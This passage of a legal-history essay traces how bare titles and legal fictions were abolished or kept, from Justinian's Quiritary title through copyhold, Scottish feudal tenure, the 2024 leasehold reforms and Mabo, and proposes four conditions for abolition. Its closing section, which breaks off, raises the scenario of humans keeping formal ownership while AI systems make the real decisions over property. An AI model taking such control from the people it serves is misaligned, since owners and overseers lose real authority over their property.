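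These corrections matter most for Dicey's explanation of the reform, but the basic contrast between wives with settlements and wives without them is still sound. By a commonly repeated estimate, about one marriage in ten had a settlement in the mid-nineteenth century. If that is roughly right, the 1882 Act confirmed the position that a small minority of wives already had and changed the position of nearly all the others.

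There is also some evidence that the legislation changed how families held their wealth. Mary Beth Combs, in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, compared couples who married before and after the 1870 Act. Wives who married under the new law held more of their wealth as personal property, which they could now keep, and less as land. This would be surprising if the Act had only confirmed what families were already doing.

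Unlike the common recovery, the settlement was impractical for most of the people who needed a workaround. Landowners complained about the cost of recoveries, but most people with an estate to free from an entail could pay it. Most wives did not own enough property to justify a settlement, and a woman who lived on her wages could hardly have put next week's pay into a trust. Settlements probably also delayed reform, because the families with the most influence in Parliament had already used them to protect their own daughters.

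Section 19 of the 1882 Act preserved existing settlements and allowed new ones, so the wealthy kept their special protection. The restraint on anticipation now mainly inconvenienced the women it was supposed to protect, who could not spend their own capital while married. In 1935 Parliament banned new restraints, but it did not remove the old ones until 1949, after Lady Mountbatten asked for a private Act to release her from hers.

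## What happened when a formal title of ownership was abolished

No one lost any property when Parliament abolished John Doe, the fictitious plaintiff, but someone who holds a formal title of ownership may expect something in return for losing it.

### Justinian and the Quiritary title

In about 530, the Roman emperor Justinian abolished a bare title of ownership. Under the older law, slaves, land in Italy and a few other valuable things passed fully to a buyer only through a formal ceremony. If the seller handed over a slave without the ceremony, he kept the Quiritary title, or ownership under the ancient law of Roman citizens, while the buyer got the slave's work and almost every other benefit.

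Roman magistrates protected the buyer. If the seller tried to take the slave back, the buyer could reply that the slave had been sold and delivered to him. If a stranger took the slave, the buyer could sue, and the judge would assume, by a fiction, that the buyer had already possessed the slave for a year. A year's possession, or two years' for land, normally made a buyer the full owner, so a bare Quiritary title usually disappeared quite quickly without legislation.

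The title had some odd effects in the meantime. The second-century jurist Gaius explained that a master without it could free a slave but could not make him a Roman citizen. If the freed slave was a young girl, her former master stood to inherit her property, but the holder of the bare title became her guardian.

By Justinian's time, according to an editor's note to Gaius's *Second Commentary*, people doing business had for many years practically ignored the distinction between property that needed a ceremony to transfer and property that did not. Justinian abolished the Quiritary title in his *Code* (book 7, title 25) on the ground that it no longer corresponded to anything. He compared the name to a riddle, said that nobody ever saw it in real affairs, and called it "an empty and superfluous word". He also complained that it frightened young men in their first law lectures.

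Justinian's law made everyone the full and lawful owner of the slaves and other things that belonged to him, and the holders of the bare title received nothing. The law did not specify which of two rival owners it meant, though its heading, on abolishing the bare Quiritary right, leaves little doubt. Justinian dealt with some of the title's side effects separately, and at about the same time he abolished the inferior status of slaves freed by a master who lacked full ownership.

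This case comes closest to a legislature abolishing a title after its substance had moved. But most of the evidence is the emperor's own description of what he was abolishing. He did not need anyone's consent, and a seller who still had some use for his old title would have had no obvious way to object.

### The Crown's feudal rights in 1660

In seventeenth-century England many landowners still held their land, in theory, from the king in return for serving him as knights. Kings had long raised their armies in other ways, but this tenure remained expensive for landowners. If a landowner died while his heir was a child, the king could take the profits of the land until the heir grew up, and could also sell the right to arrange the heir's marriage. The Court of Wards managed these rights and often sold them to a courtier or to the child's own relatives.

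Parliament closed the Court of Wards on 24 February 1646, during the Civil War, without the king's agreement, so when Charles II returned in 1660, lawyers could doubt whether the closure had ever been valid. The preamble to the *Tenures Abolition Act 1660* called the previous fourteen years an "Intermission" of the court. Parliament was worried about landowners who had left their land by will during that time, or made other arrangements that the old rules might not allow.

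The 1660 Act converted the military tenure into an ordinary one and backdated the change to the day the court closed. It also let a father appoint a guardian for his children by deed or will, since the king would no longer provide one. Both changes confirmed what families had been doing since 1646.

Unlike the empty Quiritary title, the Crown's title had produced a large income before the war and might do so again if the old law came back into force. The Act also needed Charles's assent, so he could bargain over compensation. The Commons aimed to replace the lost revenue with £100,000 a year and had to decide how to raise it.

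One proposal was to charge the land that the Act would free from feudal dues. The alternative was to give the king half of the excise, a tax on beer, cider, spirits and some other drinks. In November 1660 the Commons chose the excise by 151 votes to 149. The Act granted this half to the king and his successors for ever, at rates that included fifteen pence on a barrel of strong beer.

So people who had never owned land paid to end a burden on those who did. Arthur Annesley objected in the Commons that everyone who earned his bread by the sweat of his brow would have to pay, and that this would be a greater grievance to all than the Court of Wards had been to a few. The tax on beer also applied only to beer brewed for sale, so a labourer paid it when he bought beer at an alehouse, but a landowner whose servants brewed for the household avoided it.

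Drinkers had paid the excise since 1643, when Parliament introduced it to fund the war, but the 1660 Act made half of it permanent. *Abolition of Feudal Tenures (1660)*, a web article that follows the writer Fred Harrison, presents the Act as completing a shift from feudal dues to general taxation. That is a fair description of the bargain, although wardship had been a very poor kind of land tax, because it took a great deal from families whose landowner died while the heir was underage and nothing from their neighbours.

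Blackstone thought the Act did more for property in England than Magna Carta. This may be true for landowners, who got rid of an unpredictable charge on their families and passed most of the cost to people who had no reason to want the change.

The king remained the supreme lord of the land, but the title no longer gave him an income from orphans.

### Copyhold and the lords of manors

The landowners in Parliament were less generous to their own tenants. The 1660 Act preserved copyhold, under which people held land from the lord of a manor.

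A copyholder was an owner in most practical ways. The royal courts protected him from eviction, and he could sell the land or leave it to his children through the manor court. But the lord was the freeholder and collected dues. A new tenant paid an entry charge, called a fine, which the courts generally limited to two years' value of the land if custom had not fixed it. On some manors, the lord could take a heriot, usually the best animal, when a tenant died. The lord also normally owned the minerals, though he could not dig for them without the copyholder's consent.

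Parliament phased out copyhold over several decades. An Act of 1841 made it easier for a lord and a copyholder to agree on a price for converting the land to freehold. From 1852 either of them could generally force the other to convert, with a payment to the lord. Copyholders who disliked copyhold and could afford to convert had plenty of time to do so.

The Law of Property Act 1922 automatically converted the remaining copyholds on 1 January 1926, most into freeholds and a few into long leases. Copyholders did not have to apply for the change or pay before it took effect.

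Many of the dues continued for a while after the title had gone. The parties could agree on a lump sum to end them, or either could ask for an official valuation under rules in the Act. Any remaining dues ended at the close of 1935, but the lord had some years after that to claim compensation. The Second World War prolonged that period, and the last claims ran until 1950. Manor stewards could also claim for their lost fees, much as court officers had done a century earlier.

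The 1922 Act sensibly separated the title from the money. If each copyholder had needed to settle with his lord before becoming a freeholder, an argument over an occasional heriot could have held up the transfer of a farm. Under the Act the two could settle afterwards, and if the lord did nothing, the dues eventually ended.

The Act took away the lord's freehold and compensated him for the regular income. Unless he agreed otherwise, he kept his rights to minerals, to hold markets, and to hunt or fish. For a lord with coal under his manor, the mineral rights could be worth far more than the dues.

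### Scotland's superiors

In Scotland the feudal system still covered ordinary houses at the end of the twentieth century. A landowner who sold a plot could remain its superior for ever. The buyer, called the vassal, could live on the plot, build on it, sell it or leave it to his children. The superior could charge a yearly payment called feuduty and enforce conditions in the title, known as real burdens, such as a ban on shops or a requirement to get his permission for an extension.

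The permissions caused most of the resentment. According to Hansard, Donald Dewar, the Secretary of State for Scotland, wrote in July 1997 that the system allowed unscrupulous superiors "to charge excessive amounts" for agreeing to alterations or changes of use. Some investors had bought superiorities partly for this income, so a homeowner might have to pay a stranger who lived far away and did not care what the house looked like.

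The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Abolition of the Feudal System* (1999) came with a draft bill. Kenneth Reid, one of the commissioners, introduced it to Scottish solicitors in *Abolition of the feudal system* (1999), where he wrote, "Systems of land tenure do not lie down and die of their own accord." The bill had 71 clauses and 9 schedules and ran to about 100 pages, because so many other rules about land depended on the feudal ones.

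The new Scottish Parliament passed the Abolition of Feudal Tenure etc. (Scotland) Act in 2000, and its main change took effect on 28 November 2004. Section 2 turned the vassal's interest into simple ownership of the land. Every other feudal estate "shall, on that day, cease to exist". The Crown lost its position as "Paramount Superior", the term used in the Land Reform Review Group's *The land of Scotland and the common good*, but kept other property rights in Scotland.

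#### What the superior received

The former vassal had to compensate the superior for the lost feuduty, if the superior asked. The amount was the sum that would produce the same yearly income if invested in a government stock, 2½% Consolidated Stock, at its market price just before abolition. In symbols, if *F* is the yearly feuduty and *P* is the price of stock with a face value of £100, then

compensation = *F* × *P* ÷ 2.5.

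Suppose the feuduty was £5 a year, and stock with a face value of £100 cost £50 and paid £2.50 a year. The superior needed £200 of face value to replace his income. That would cost £100, which is what the homeowner owed him.

Superiors had two years to serve a notice claiming the money, but for many it was hardly worth the trouble. At the price in the example, a superior owed £1 a year could claim £20, and might have spent more than that on a solicitor. An Act of 1974 had already banned new feuduties and required owners to buy out most existing ones when they sold a property. The Scottish Law Commission estimated that only about 10% of feuduties were still payable.

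But not every feuduty was small. Shortly before abolition, Drane (2004), in *Feudal law*, warned solicitors that the compensation provisions "may be very significant". On the same assumptions, a feuduty of £10,000 on a commercial site would have cost the site's owner £200,000.

#### What the superior could save

A superior who wanted to keep a condition on somebody else's land generally had to register a notice before 28 November 2004.

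- He could attach the condition to other land he owned nearby. This usually required a building on that land, within 100 metres of the restricted property, that people lived in or regularly used.
- He could keep a right of first refusal if the property came up for sale.
- A conservation body could keep a condition that protected a building or landscape.
- A superior who had sold land cheaply because of a restriction on its use could reserve a claim to compensation. For example, if he had almost given away a site for a village hall and the owner later built houses there, he might recover up to the discount he had originally given. The breach normally had to happen within twenty years of abolition.

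The 100-metre rule is a simple test of whether the superior had a reason to care. Unlike an investor in another city, a person who lived next door would notice a new factory. The test is crude, since a neighbour 110 metres away might care just as much, but it spared the courts from examining each superior's motives.

Superiors who could not use any of these exceptions lost the power to charge for permission, generally without compensation. The better argument favours this result, because the conditions existed to protect neighbouring land or the character of a place, and a superior who used them only to sell exemptions had no interest in enforcing them. Those who had bought superiorities as an investment could still reasonably complain, since the fees were lawful and they had paid for the right to demand them.

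A separate Act of 2003 preserved some conditions for the benefit of neighbours, but this part of the reform has worked less well. In older housing developments, it can be hard to tell which neighbours may enforce a condition that the original superior imposed on all the houses. Scottish Legal News reports, in *Law on real burdens ‘too difficult to apply’ and should be reformed*, that the Commission now wants to replace the section that gives neighbours this right.

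### Who paid for the four titles

| Title and date it ended | Who held the title | Who had the main benefit | Who legislated | What the holder received | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiritary title, about 530 | A seller who had skipped the ceremony | The buyer | The emperor | Nothing | Nobody |
| Feudal lordship over knights' land, 1660 | The king | The landowner | Parliament, with the king's assent | Half of the excise, for ever | People who bought the taxed drinks |
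| Lord's title to copyhold, 1926 | The lord of the manor | The copyholder | Parliament | Compensation for dues, and continued mineral rights | The copyholder |
| Scottish superiority, 2004 | The superior | The vassal | The Scottish Parliament | Compensation for feuduty, and some saved conditions | The vassal |

These legislatures compensated owners only for lost income, so the holder of a title without any income got nothing. The king received the best terms, probably as much because he could refuse the bill as because of the value of what he gave up.

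In the two later cases, earlier legislation had already moved much of the substance of ownership away from the lords and superiors, who received money as it went. Most copyholders had been able to buy the freehold of their land since 1852, and Scottish sales had been extinguishing feuduties since 1974. When the final Acts came, the lords and superiors had much less left to defend than their predecessors.

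These four cases suggest that holders of a bare title are more likely to be compensated if they can point to a regular payment or have some say over whether the statute passes, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

### English freeholders and the 2024 Act

The Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024 concerns a title that is still worth a lot of money. Most buyers of flats in England and Wales get a long lease, perhaps for 99 or 125 years, while somebody else owns the freehold. The leaseholder pays most of the home's value at the start and usually looks after the home like an owner. But the lease loses value as it gets shorter, and in principle the home goes back to the freeholder when the lease ends. Many leaseholders also pay a yearly ground rent. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Beginning of the end for thousand year old leasehold system* (2026) estimates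 that there are about 5.1 million leasehold homes.

Since 1967 Parliament has allowed more and more leaseholders to force the freeholder to sell them the freehold or extend their lease. The 2024 Act reduces the price but does not abolish the freeholder's title.

According to the official summary of the High Court's *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025), the price a leaseholder previously paid was the present value of the freeholder's right to get the home back, plus the value of the remaining ground rent. If the lease had 80 years or less to run, she usually also paid half of the "marriage value", which is the extra value the home has when one person owns both the lease and the freehold.

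Suppose a home would be worth £300,000 as a freehold. The lease has 60 years left and is worth £240,000, and the ground rent is £200 a year. If valuers discount the freeholder's future ownership at 5% a year and the ground rent at 6%, the price is roughly this:

| Part of the price | Old rules | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Right to get the home back in 60 years | £16,100 | £16,100 |
| Ground rent until then | £3,200 | £3,200 |
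| Half of the marriage value | £20,350 | Nothing |
| Total | £39,650 | £19,300 |

The Act also caps the ground rent that valuers may count at 0.1% of the home's freehold value, or £300 a year in this example. The cap does not affect a rent of £200, but a freeholder entitled to £1,000 a year would lose most of the part of the price that compensates for ground rent. Leaseholders previously had to pay the freeholder's professional fees as well as their own, but under the Act each side pays its own.

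Six groups of landlords challenged these changes as a breach of their human right to property. They included the Cadogan and Grosvenor estates, which own large parts of central London, and two charitable trusts. Propertymark's *Freeholder court case forces delay in leasehold law* reports that about 390,000 leaseholds were involved.

The High Court dismissed all six claims on 24 October 2025. The judges held that Parliament had a legitimate aim of addressing the unfairness of a system in which people buy an asset that shrinks to nothing and have little control over it. This was wider than the aim the landlords had argued for, which was only to make homes cheaper for people who lived in them. The judges found that the three changes struck a fair balance and that freeholders would still receive compensation reasonably related to market value. Parliament did not have to make an exception for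 charities, or for leaseholders who rented out homes as a business.

The court relied partly on *James v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights in 1986 rejected a similar challenge to the Act of 1967 by the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate. Under the Act's original terms, some leaseholders paid for the land but not the house, on the theory that they or earlier leaseholders had already paid for the building.

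The hardest part of the dispute is marriage value, the gain from combining the freeholder's and leaseholder's interests. Freeholders can point out that the gain is real, that it can't exist without both interests, and that investors paid more for freeholds because they expected a share of it. But the gain is large mainly because the lease is running out, and the leaseholder has nobody else to buy from. If Parliament thinks the shrinking lease is itself unfair, it makes sense not to pay the freeholder extra for ending it. The court took much the same view when it stressed the direct link between marriage value and the shrinking lease.

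#### The position in December 2026

The dispute continues in the Court of Appeal, which gave permission for a further challenge in April 2026, according to Ashfords' *Lease extensions* (2026). According to Ashley Wilson's *Court of Appeal grants permission to appeal in leasehold reform human rights* (2026), the permission reportedly covers every ground, though some of the original claimants have dropped out. The HomeOwners Alliance's *Leasehold Reform Latest News 2026* (2026) gives April 2027 as the expected hearing date.

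Leaseholders cannot yet use the new price rules. The housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, says that the 2024 Act contains flaws that only another Act can correct. The government also has to set the discount rates, and in July 2026 it published a consultation on them, *Leasehold enfranchisement valuation rates*. In the example above, cutting the first rate from 5% to 4% would raise the price under the new rules from £19,300 to about £31,700, returning more than half of the leaseholder's saving to the freeholder.

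The government introduced the correcting bill on 19 November 2026. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Historic move to dismantle leasehold and transform homeownership* (2026) says the bill would also limit the ground rent leaseholders pay to £250 a year, probably from 2028. The rent would fall to zero after 40 years. From around 2031, most new flats would have to use commonhold, under which residents own their flats outright and run the building together.

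Existing blocks could switch to commonhold with the support of half the leaseholders, and the others could stay on modified leases until they sold. The bill would not convert every lease on a single day, whereas Parliament did so with copyhold in 1926. Pennycook expects leasehold to "wither on the vine", so freeholders would keep a title they could sell and draw income from for some time.

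## Forms that ended without a statute, and forms that never ended

Parliament abolished copyhold, the common recovery and trial by battle. Studying only abolished forms cannot show how often legislatures remove a form that has lost its purpose, because the sample is biased: it leaves out the forms that judges dropped themselves and the ones still in use.

### Fuller on how fictions die

Lon Fuller thought a legal fiction could end in two ways. Lawyers may reject the false statement and openly state the rule they were applying, or they may keep the words until their meaning has changed so much that the statement is no longer false.

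In the nineteenth century, American children sometimes hurt themselves playing on railway turntables, the rotating platforms that turned engines around. A railway owed very little to trespassers, so some courts held that it had "invited" the children by leaving such a tempting machine in the open. A court could reject this fiction and say that landowners must protect children who are likely to trespass near something dangerous, or it could keep the old wording and let "invite" come to include tempting a child. The American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of American law, took roughly the first approach in 1934.

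The best-known fiction to fade through a change of meaning is that a corporation is a person. *The Corporation Is a Person* quotes a parliamentary record of 1444 stating that the master and brethren of a hospital were, under that name, "persones able to purchase" land. Three centuries later, Blackstone distinguished natural persons, made by God, from artificial persons, made by human laws.

The word "person" was still ambiguous in 1880. An Act of 1868 prohibited any "person" who was not a registered pharmacist from selling poisons, and a company had sold them through a qualified employee. The House of Lords held that the company had committed no offence, because Parliament had not meant "person" to include a company. Lord Blackburn said that the word did not include companies in ordinary speech. The Interpretation Act 1889 provided that "person" in later statutes would include a company unless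 the context showed otherwise. In 1896 the House of Lords held in *Salomon v Salomon* that a bootmaker who owned all but six of his company's 20,007 shares was not liable for its debts, because the company was legally a different person.

So a statute helped end this fiction, though only by defining a word. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, questioned whether corporate personhood is a knowing falsehood at all, or just a status that the law confers. If lawyers can seriously ask this, the change in the word's meaning is probably almost complete.

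The old word can still affect court decisions. *Constitutional Fictions* describes the idea of a corporation as a person with constitutional protections as having "spread like kudzu", an invasive vine. In 2014 the US Supreme Court relied partly on a statutory definition of "person" when it let some family-owned companies refuse, on religious grounds, to provide insurance for certain contraceptives. The definition did not settle the case, but it strongly supported the companies' argument that they counted as persons.

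Changing the meaning of a word can also be awkward, because the same word usually appears in other rules. *Fictions in Legal Reasoning* (Oza 2022) discusses a girl born a few months after her father died. Death benefits went to people who were his dependants when he died, so the court assumed that she had already been born by then. Oza argues that such a fiction lets a court extend a rule to a particular kind of case without reinterpreting its terms. A court that redefined "dependant" would have to consider the effect on other rules that use the word, which is a respectable reason for keeping some fictions indefinitely.

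Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, thought cases like this involved no real pretence, because the law just gives both kinds of child the same benefit. Oza replies with the example of benefit of clergy. In 1598 no lawyer would have accepted, as a statement of the law, that the courts hanged pickpockets unless they were clergymen or could pretend to read Psalm 51. Kelsen's version describes what the courts did, but not the reasons they could give. Lawyers reject a fiction, in Fuller's sense, when they become willing to state the rule as Kelsen would have stated it.

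### The implied contract

English judges rejected one important fiction themselves, though it took them most of a century. If a customer pays the same bill twice by mistake, the recipient has to return the second payment, even though he has not promised to. Claimants had long recovered such money through an action based on a promise, so they alleged that he had made one.

The Common Law Procedure Act 1852 made the allegation unnecessary. By then, however, many lawyers believed that the recipient owed the money because of an implied contract, and judges still used that theory to decide cases after the Act. *Old Fictions* (Shmilovits, 2022) includes this kind of claim, called quasi-contract, among eleven early fictions.

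The implied contract theory did harm in *Sinclair v Brougham* (1914). A building society had collapsed after running a bank without the legal power to do so. The House of Lords held that the depositors could not recover their money under an implied contract, because a real promise by the society to repay them would have been void. In effect, the judges tested the legality of a promise that nobody had made. The depositors received a share of the remaining assets only through a separate claim in equity. Fuller later wrote that a fiction is wholly safe only when its users are fully aware that it is false, and *Sinclair* is a good example of the danger.

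*United Australia v Barclays Bank* (1941) began when a company secretary, without authority, signed over one of United Australia's cheques to another company. Barclays collected the money. United Australia sued the other company for repayment, dropped the case when that company went into liquidation, and then sued Barclays. Barclays argued that by suing for repayment, United Australia had treated the money as a debt due under an implied contract, and so had accepted the transaction and could no longer call it wrongful.

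The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Atkin said that when such ghosts stood in the path of justice "clanking their mediaeval chains", a judge should pass through them undeterred. The decision stopped the fiction from defeating United Australia's claim, but lawyers continued to disagree about what should replace the fiction.

Academic writers and some judges developed the principle that a person must give back a benefit gained unjustly at someone else's expense. The House of Lords accepted that principle in 1991. Five years later it decided *Westdeutsche Landesbank v Islington*, in which a German bank had paid £2.5 million to a London council under a financial contract that the council had no power to make. Any promise to repay would have been void, like the one imagined in *Sinclair*. The council had by then accepted that it had to return the balance, and the appeal concerned only interest.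 Lord Browne-Wilkinson nevertheless rejected the implied contract and said that *Sinclair* was wrong on this point.

*Recovering Legal Fictions* quotes Fuller as thinking it "exceedingly questionable" whether a fiction is ever convenient when a judge can state the new rule instead. For a long time, though, judges had no agreed rule to state for the implied contract. Del Mar (2013), in *Legal fictions and legal change*, also defends the view of fictions as experiments. That view fits the implied contract better than the late common recovery, because the courts that had started the experiment with implied contracts also had the power to end it.

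Judges can often reform a legal fiction without a statute. Shmilovits told Wolfson College, Cambridge, that judges had made and maintained the large majority of the fictions in the book and could reform them if they wished. Some fictions are superficial patches, but others support so much of the surrounding law that removing them would mean reorganising it.

Judges also invent new fictions. Jeremiah Smith's *Surviving Fictions* (1917) points out that the English courts invented one 25 years after the death of Bentham, who had not expected anyone to do so again. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), an agent agreed to lease out a farm, honestly but wrongly believing that he had the owner's authority. The court held that he had impliedly promised the tenant that he had this authority, and that the tenant could claim damages for breach of that promise. English courts still apply the rule, which protects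 people who deal with agents, and the invented promise seems to cause little trouble.

### Terra nullius

The High Court of Australia rejected a far more harmful fiction in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). British colonial lawyers had assumed that Australia had no settled law or landowners when the colonists arrived. In 1889 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, described early New South Wales as practically unoccupied. Later lawyers called this assumption *terra nullius*, Latin for land belonging to nobody. The assumption made the Crown the full owner of land where Aboriginal people had lived for tens of thousands of years.

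Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands between Australia and New Guinea, sued Queensland in 1982. Meriam families had gardens with recognised boundaries and passed them on to relatives. In 1985 the Queensland Parliament tried to extinguish any such land rights retrospectively and without compensation, but the High Court held that this conflicted with the national Racial Discrimination Act 1975.

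In June 1992 the High Court decided for the Meriam people by six judges to one. Justice Brennan reasoned that the Crown had acquired sovereignty and an ultimate title to the land, but not full ownership of land that people already occupied. Their rights survived unless a government had validly ended them, for example by granting the land to a settler.

Critics have pointed out that earlier Australian judges had hardly ever used the phrase *terra nullius*, and some think the court exaggerated the doctrine it was overturning. They have a fair point about the phrase, but the assumption that Indigenous people had no legal title was real. An Australian judge relied on it in 1971 to reject a claim by the Yolngu people of the Northern Territory.

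The judges ended the fiction without settling all of its consequences. They left existing freehold titles intact, and a narrow majority held that governments had not generally owed compensation for ending native title. Parliament then passed the Native Title Act 1993, which confirmed doubtful grants of land, provided for compensation in some cases and set up a tribunal.

John Doe's imaginary lease helped a landowner recover what was already his, whereas *terra nullius* was used to take land in Australia from its occupants. Governments and people with Crown grants benefited from the fiction, and Indigenous Australians were a small minority of voters. The national Parliament created some land rights in the Northern Territory in 1976 but left the general assumption in place. Waiting for a legislature to abolish it could have taken much longer.

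Courts can sometimes end a fiction even when a legislature has enacted it. The doctrine of civil death treats convicted felons as dead for certain purposes, such as bringing a lawsuit or leaving a will (C4eJournal, 2017). Rhode Island had a statute applying it to prisoners with life sentences. Two of them wanted to sue over injuries suffered in prison, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court struck the statute down as unconstitutional.

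### Forms still in use

#### The Crown's title to land

In theory, the Crown is still the only absolute owner of land in England, and a freeholder holds an estate from it. But freeholders pay the Crown no rent for their estates and do not need its permission to sell them.

The Crown's title is still useful when a freehold ends. Suppose a company goes bankrupt owning a polluted factory site, and its liquidator gives up the land because cleaning it would cost more than the land is worth. The freehold ends and the land returns to the Crown through escheat. The Crown can then sell a new freehold to someone willing to take on the site.

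The feudal theory mainly inconvenienced the Crown, which could not register land it had never granted to anyone, because the register recorded estates and the Crown held no estate in that land. Section 79 of the Land Registration Act 2002 solved this by letting the monarch grant a freehold to herself, which Parliament found easier than replacing the theory.

Scotland abolished the Crown's feudal position in 2004, and ownerless land there still goes to the Crown under other rules. So England could do without the title. But reformers would have to check a great many rules about land to make sure none depended on it, and few people would notice any improvement.

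#### Nominal consideration

English courts generally enforce a promise only if it is made by deed or the other person gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Consideration can be almost worthless. In *Chappell v Nestlé* (1960) it included three chocolate wrappers that the company threw away, and Lord Somervell remarked that a peppercorn would be enough even if the person receiving it disliked pepper. Two people can therefore make a gift binding by pretending it is a sale for £1.

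The rule mostly harms people who don't know about it. A man named Hudson promised £20,000 to a fund to pay off chapel debts, and died after paying £12,000. In 1885 a court held that his estate did not owe the rest, because he had received nothing in return and had not made the promise in a deed, which would have bound him.

In 1937 an official committee of lawyers recommended enforcing written promises without consideration, but Parliament never adopted the idea. Fuller gave a good defence of formalities in *Consideration and Form* (1941). They provide evidence of a promise, make people think before committing themselves, and show people how to make a promise that a court will enforce. A nominal payment of £1 does all three quite cheaply, although a signed document would probably do them better.

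Parliament gave the peppercorn a new use in the Leasehold Reform (Ground Rent) Act 2022, which limits ground rent on most new long residential leases to one peppercorn a year.

#### Royal assent

A bill becomes an Act only when the monarch assents to it. This formality fixes when the bill becomes law and confirms that both Houses have agreed to the same text. It used to interrupt debates, because members of the Commons had to go to the House of Lords to hear the announcement. Since the Royal Assent Act 1967, the Speaker of each House has usually announced it there instead.

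A more serious risk is that someone will try to use the power. In 2019 some lawyers suggested that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent to a bill meant to stop Britain leaving the European Union without an agreement. Ministers did not give that advice, and she assented. Other lawyers thought the advice would have been improper, but they were arguing about a question that most people had regarded as settled for three centuries.

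The Grand Duke's approval of new laws caused Luxembourg almost no trouble until December 2008, when Grand Duke Henri treated it as a real decision and said that his conscience would not let him approve a bill legalising euthanasia. Within about three months, parliament amended the constitution, with his agreement, so that he would only proclaim new laws and no longer approve them.

#### The order of deaths

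Legislatures also keep some fictions deliberately. If two people die and nobody can tell who died first, section 184 of the Law of Property Act 1925 generally treats the older as having died first. In 2016 John and Ann Scarle died of hypothermia at home in Essex. Each had a daughter from an earlier relationship, and the house would go to the daughter of whichever of them died second. The medical evidence was inconclusive, so the High Court applied the rule in 2019. John was older, so he was treated as having died first, and Ann's daughter inherited the house.

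This was hard on John's daughter, since her father may well have died second. But any other rule would have been about as arbitrary, and without a rule the families could have argued indefinitely.

### Shmilovits's test for keeping a fiction

*Legal Fictions in Private Law* leads up to a test of which fictions judges should accept. Shmilovits sets it out in the chapter *An Acceptance Test for Fictions* (2022), combining a Retention Test for existing fictions with a stricter Creation Test for new ones. Shmilovits starts from a preference for truth over fiction, but gives weight to a conservative argument for leaving settled law alone and to whether there is manifest injustice. The motives of the people who invented the fiction are irrelevant to the test.

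*New Fictions Explored* (Shmilovits, 2022) examines seven modern legal devices and, for each one that turns out to be a fiction, compares keeping it with adopting a specific replacement. This is a sensible precaution, and Parliament took it in 1827 when it replaced benefit of clergy with explicit sentencing rules.

The test's answer for the implied contract seems to depend on the date. The fiction was already old in 1914, so the more lenient Retention Test would have applied. Leaving the depositors without an ordinary claim to their money was a serious injustice, but judges had not agreed on a replacement, and the conservative argument had some force. By 1996 they had accepted a principle of unjust enrichment that explained the same cases without an invented promise. The injustice remained possible and little could be said for the fiction by then, so the test supports the decision in *Westdeutsche*.

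Ignoring motives also seems right here. Claimants first alleged these promises to get around the old forms of action. It would be difficult to decide whether that was dishonest or merely practical, and the answer would not have helped a judge in 1996.

The test is less useful for a bare title. The Crown really does hold title to land, so it is not false to say so. The test also can't be used to predict what a legislature will do, since Shmilovits wrote it mainly to guide judges.

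### Conditions for abolition

The abolished and surviving forms differ in ways that suggest four conditions. These are an inference from the history, not a theory that Fuller, Shmilovits or the other writers put forward. A legislature is more likely to abolish a form if:

1. the form costs people a noticeable amount of money, time or risk;
2. a substitute is ready to do whatever useful work the form still does;
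3. someone other than the holder of the title can change the law; and
4. the holders lose little, or somebody pays them.

| Form | Costly? | Substitute ready? | Can others legislate? | Holders lose little or are paid? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common recovery | Yes | Yes, a deed | Yes | Yes | Abolished 1833 |
| John Doe's lawsuit | Yes | Yes, a writ with real names | Yes | No title to lose | Abolished 1852 |
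| Crown's feudal dues | Yes | Yes, the excise | Only with the king's assent | Paid | Abolished 1660 |
| Quiritary title | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Abolished about 530 |
| Trial by battle | Rarely | No | Yes | Mostly | Abolished 1819 |
| Husband's title to his wife's property | Yes | Yes, separate property | No, only men sat in Parliament | No | Removed in stages from 1870 |
| Crown's ultimate title to land | Hardly | Yes, as in Scotland | Only with royal assent | Yes | Survives |
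| Nominal consideration | Somewhat | Yes, a deed | Yes | No title to lose | Survives |
| Royal assent | Hardly | Could be designed | Only with royal assent | Yes | Survives |
| *Terra nullius* | Yes, to Indigenous people | Yes, native title | Yes, but most voters had little reason to | Unclear in advance | Ended by a court in 1992 |

The common recovery and John Doe's lawsuit fit the pattern well, since statutes abolished both after their substance had moved. Other forms survive even though each has a workable substitute or could easily be given one. This suggests that the burden a form imposes matters most, because a legislature rarely finds time to abolish something that bothers almost nobody.

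The Quiritary title fits the pattern badly, because Justinian abolished it although it was causing little trouble. He was reorganising the whole of Roman law at the time, so one more small abolition took little effort. Trial by battle fits badly too. It had been harmless for generations, but as in Luxembourg, the form caused trouble once somebody used it, and one notorious case was enough to bring about its abolition. Parliament abolished certain private prosecutions at the same time and provided no substitute for either.

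Married women's property fits the pattern least well. An all-male Parliament took valuable rights from husbands without compensation. It reduced the loss by letting husbands in existing marriages keep what they already had, but that can't fully explain the change. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argued in 2009 that men had conflicting interests, because they wanted power over their own wives but also protection for their daughters. The women who campaigned for the change also deserve much of the credit. So a group that holds both the title and the power to legislate may still give up the title if its members have other interests or come under enough pressure from other people.

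These comparisons are a weak test, because the conditions were drawn from the same cases. They are also little help in predicting when a form will end. The common recovery had met all four conditions by 1766, when Blackstone published his substitute, but it lasted another 67 years.

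## What formal human ownership under AI control would be in law

The legal forms in this history separated what the law recognised from who benefited or decided in practice. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar separation, in which humans continue to own companies and land while AI systems make the decisions about that property.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, says that AI systems currently have no property rights and cannot bear liability, and that legal systems almost always treat them as tools. If an AI system trades shares at a profit, the money belongs to the person or company whose account it used. Brensing also reports that applications to recognise an AI system called DABUS as an inventor failed in Australia, the UK, the US, the European Union and Switzerland, because patent law there recognises only human inventors.

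### Laws about AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, which can own property, make contracts and sue in their own names, as companies can. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where, since 2022, legislators have introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood or consciousness, or make related rules. Four of these bills have passed.

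| State | Latest known position |
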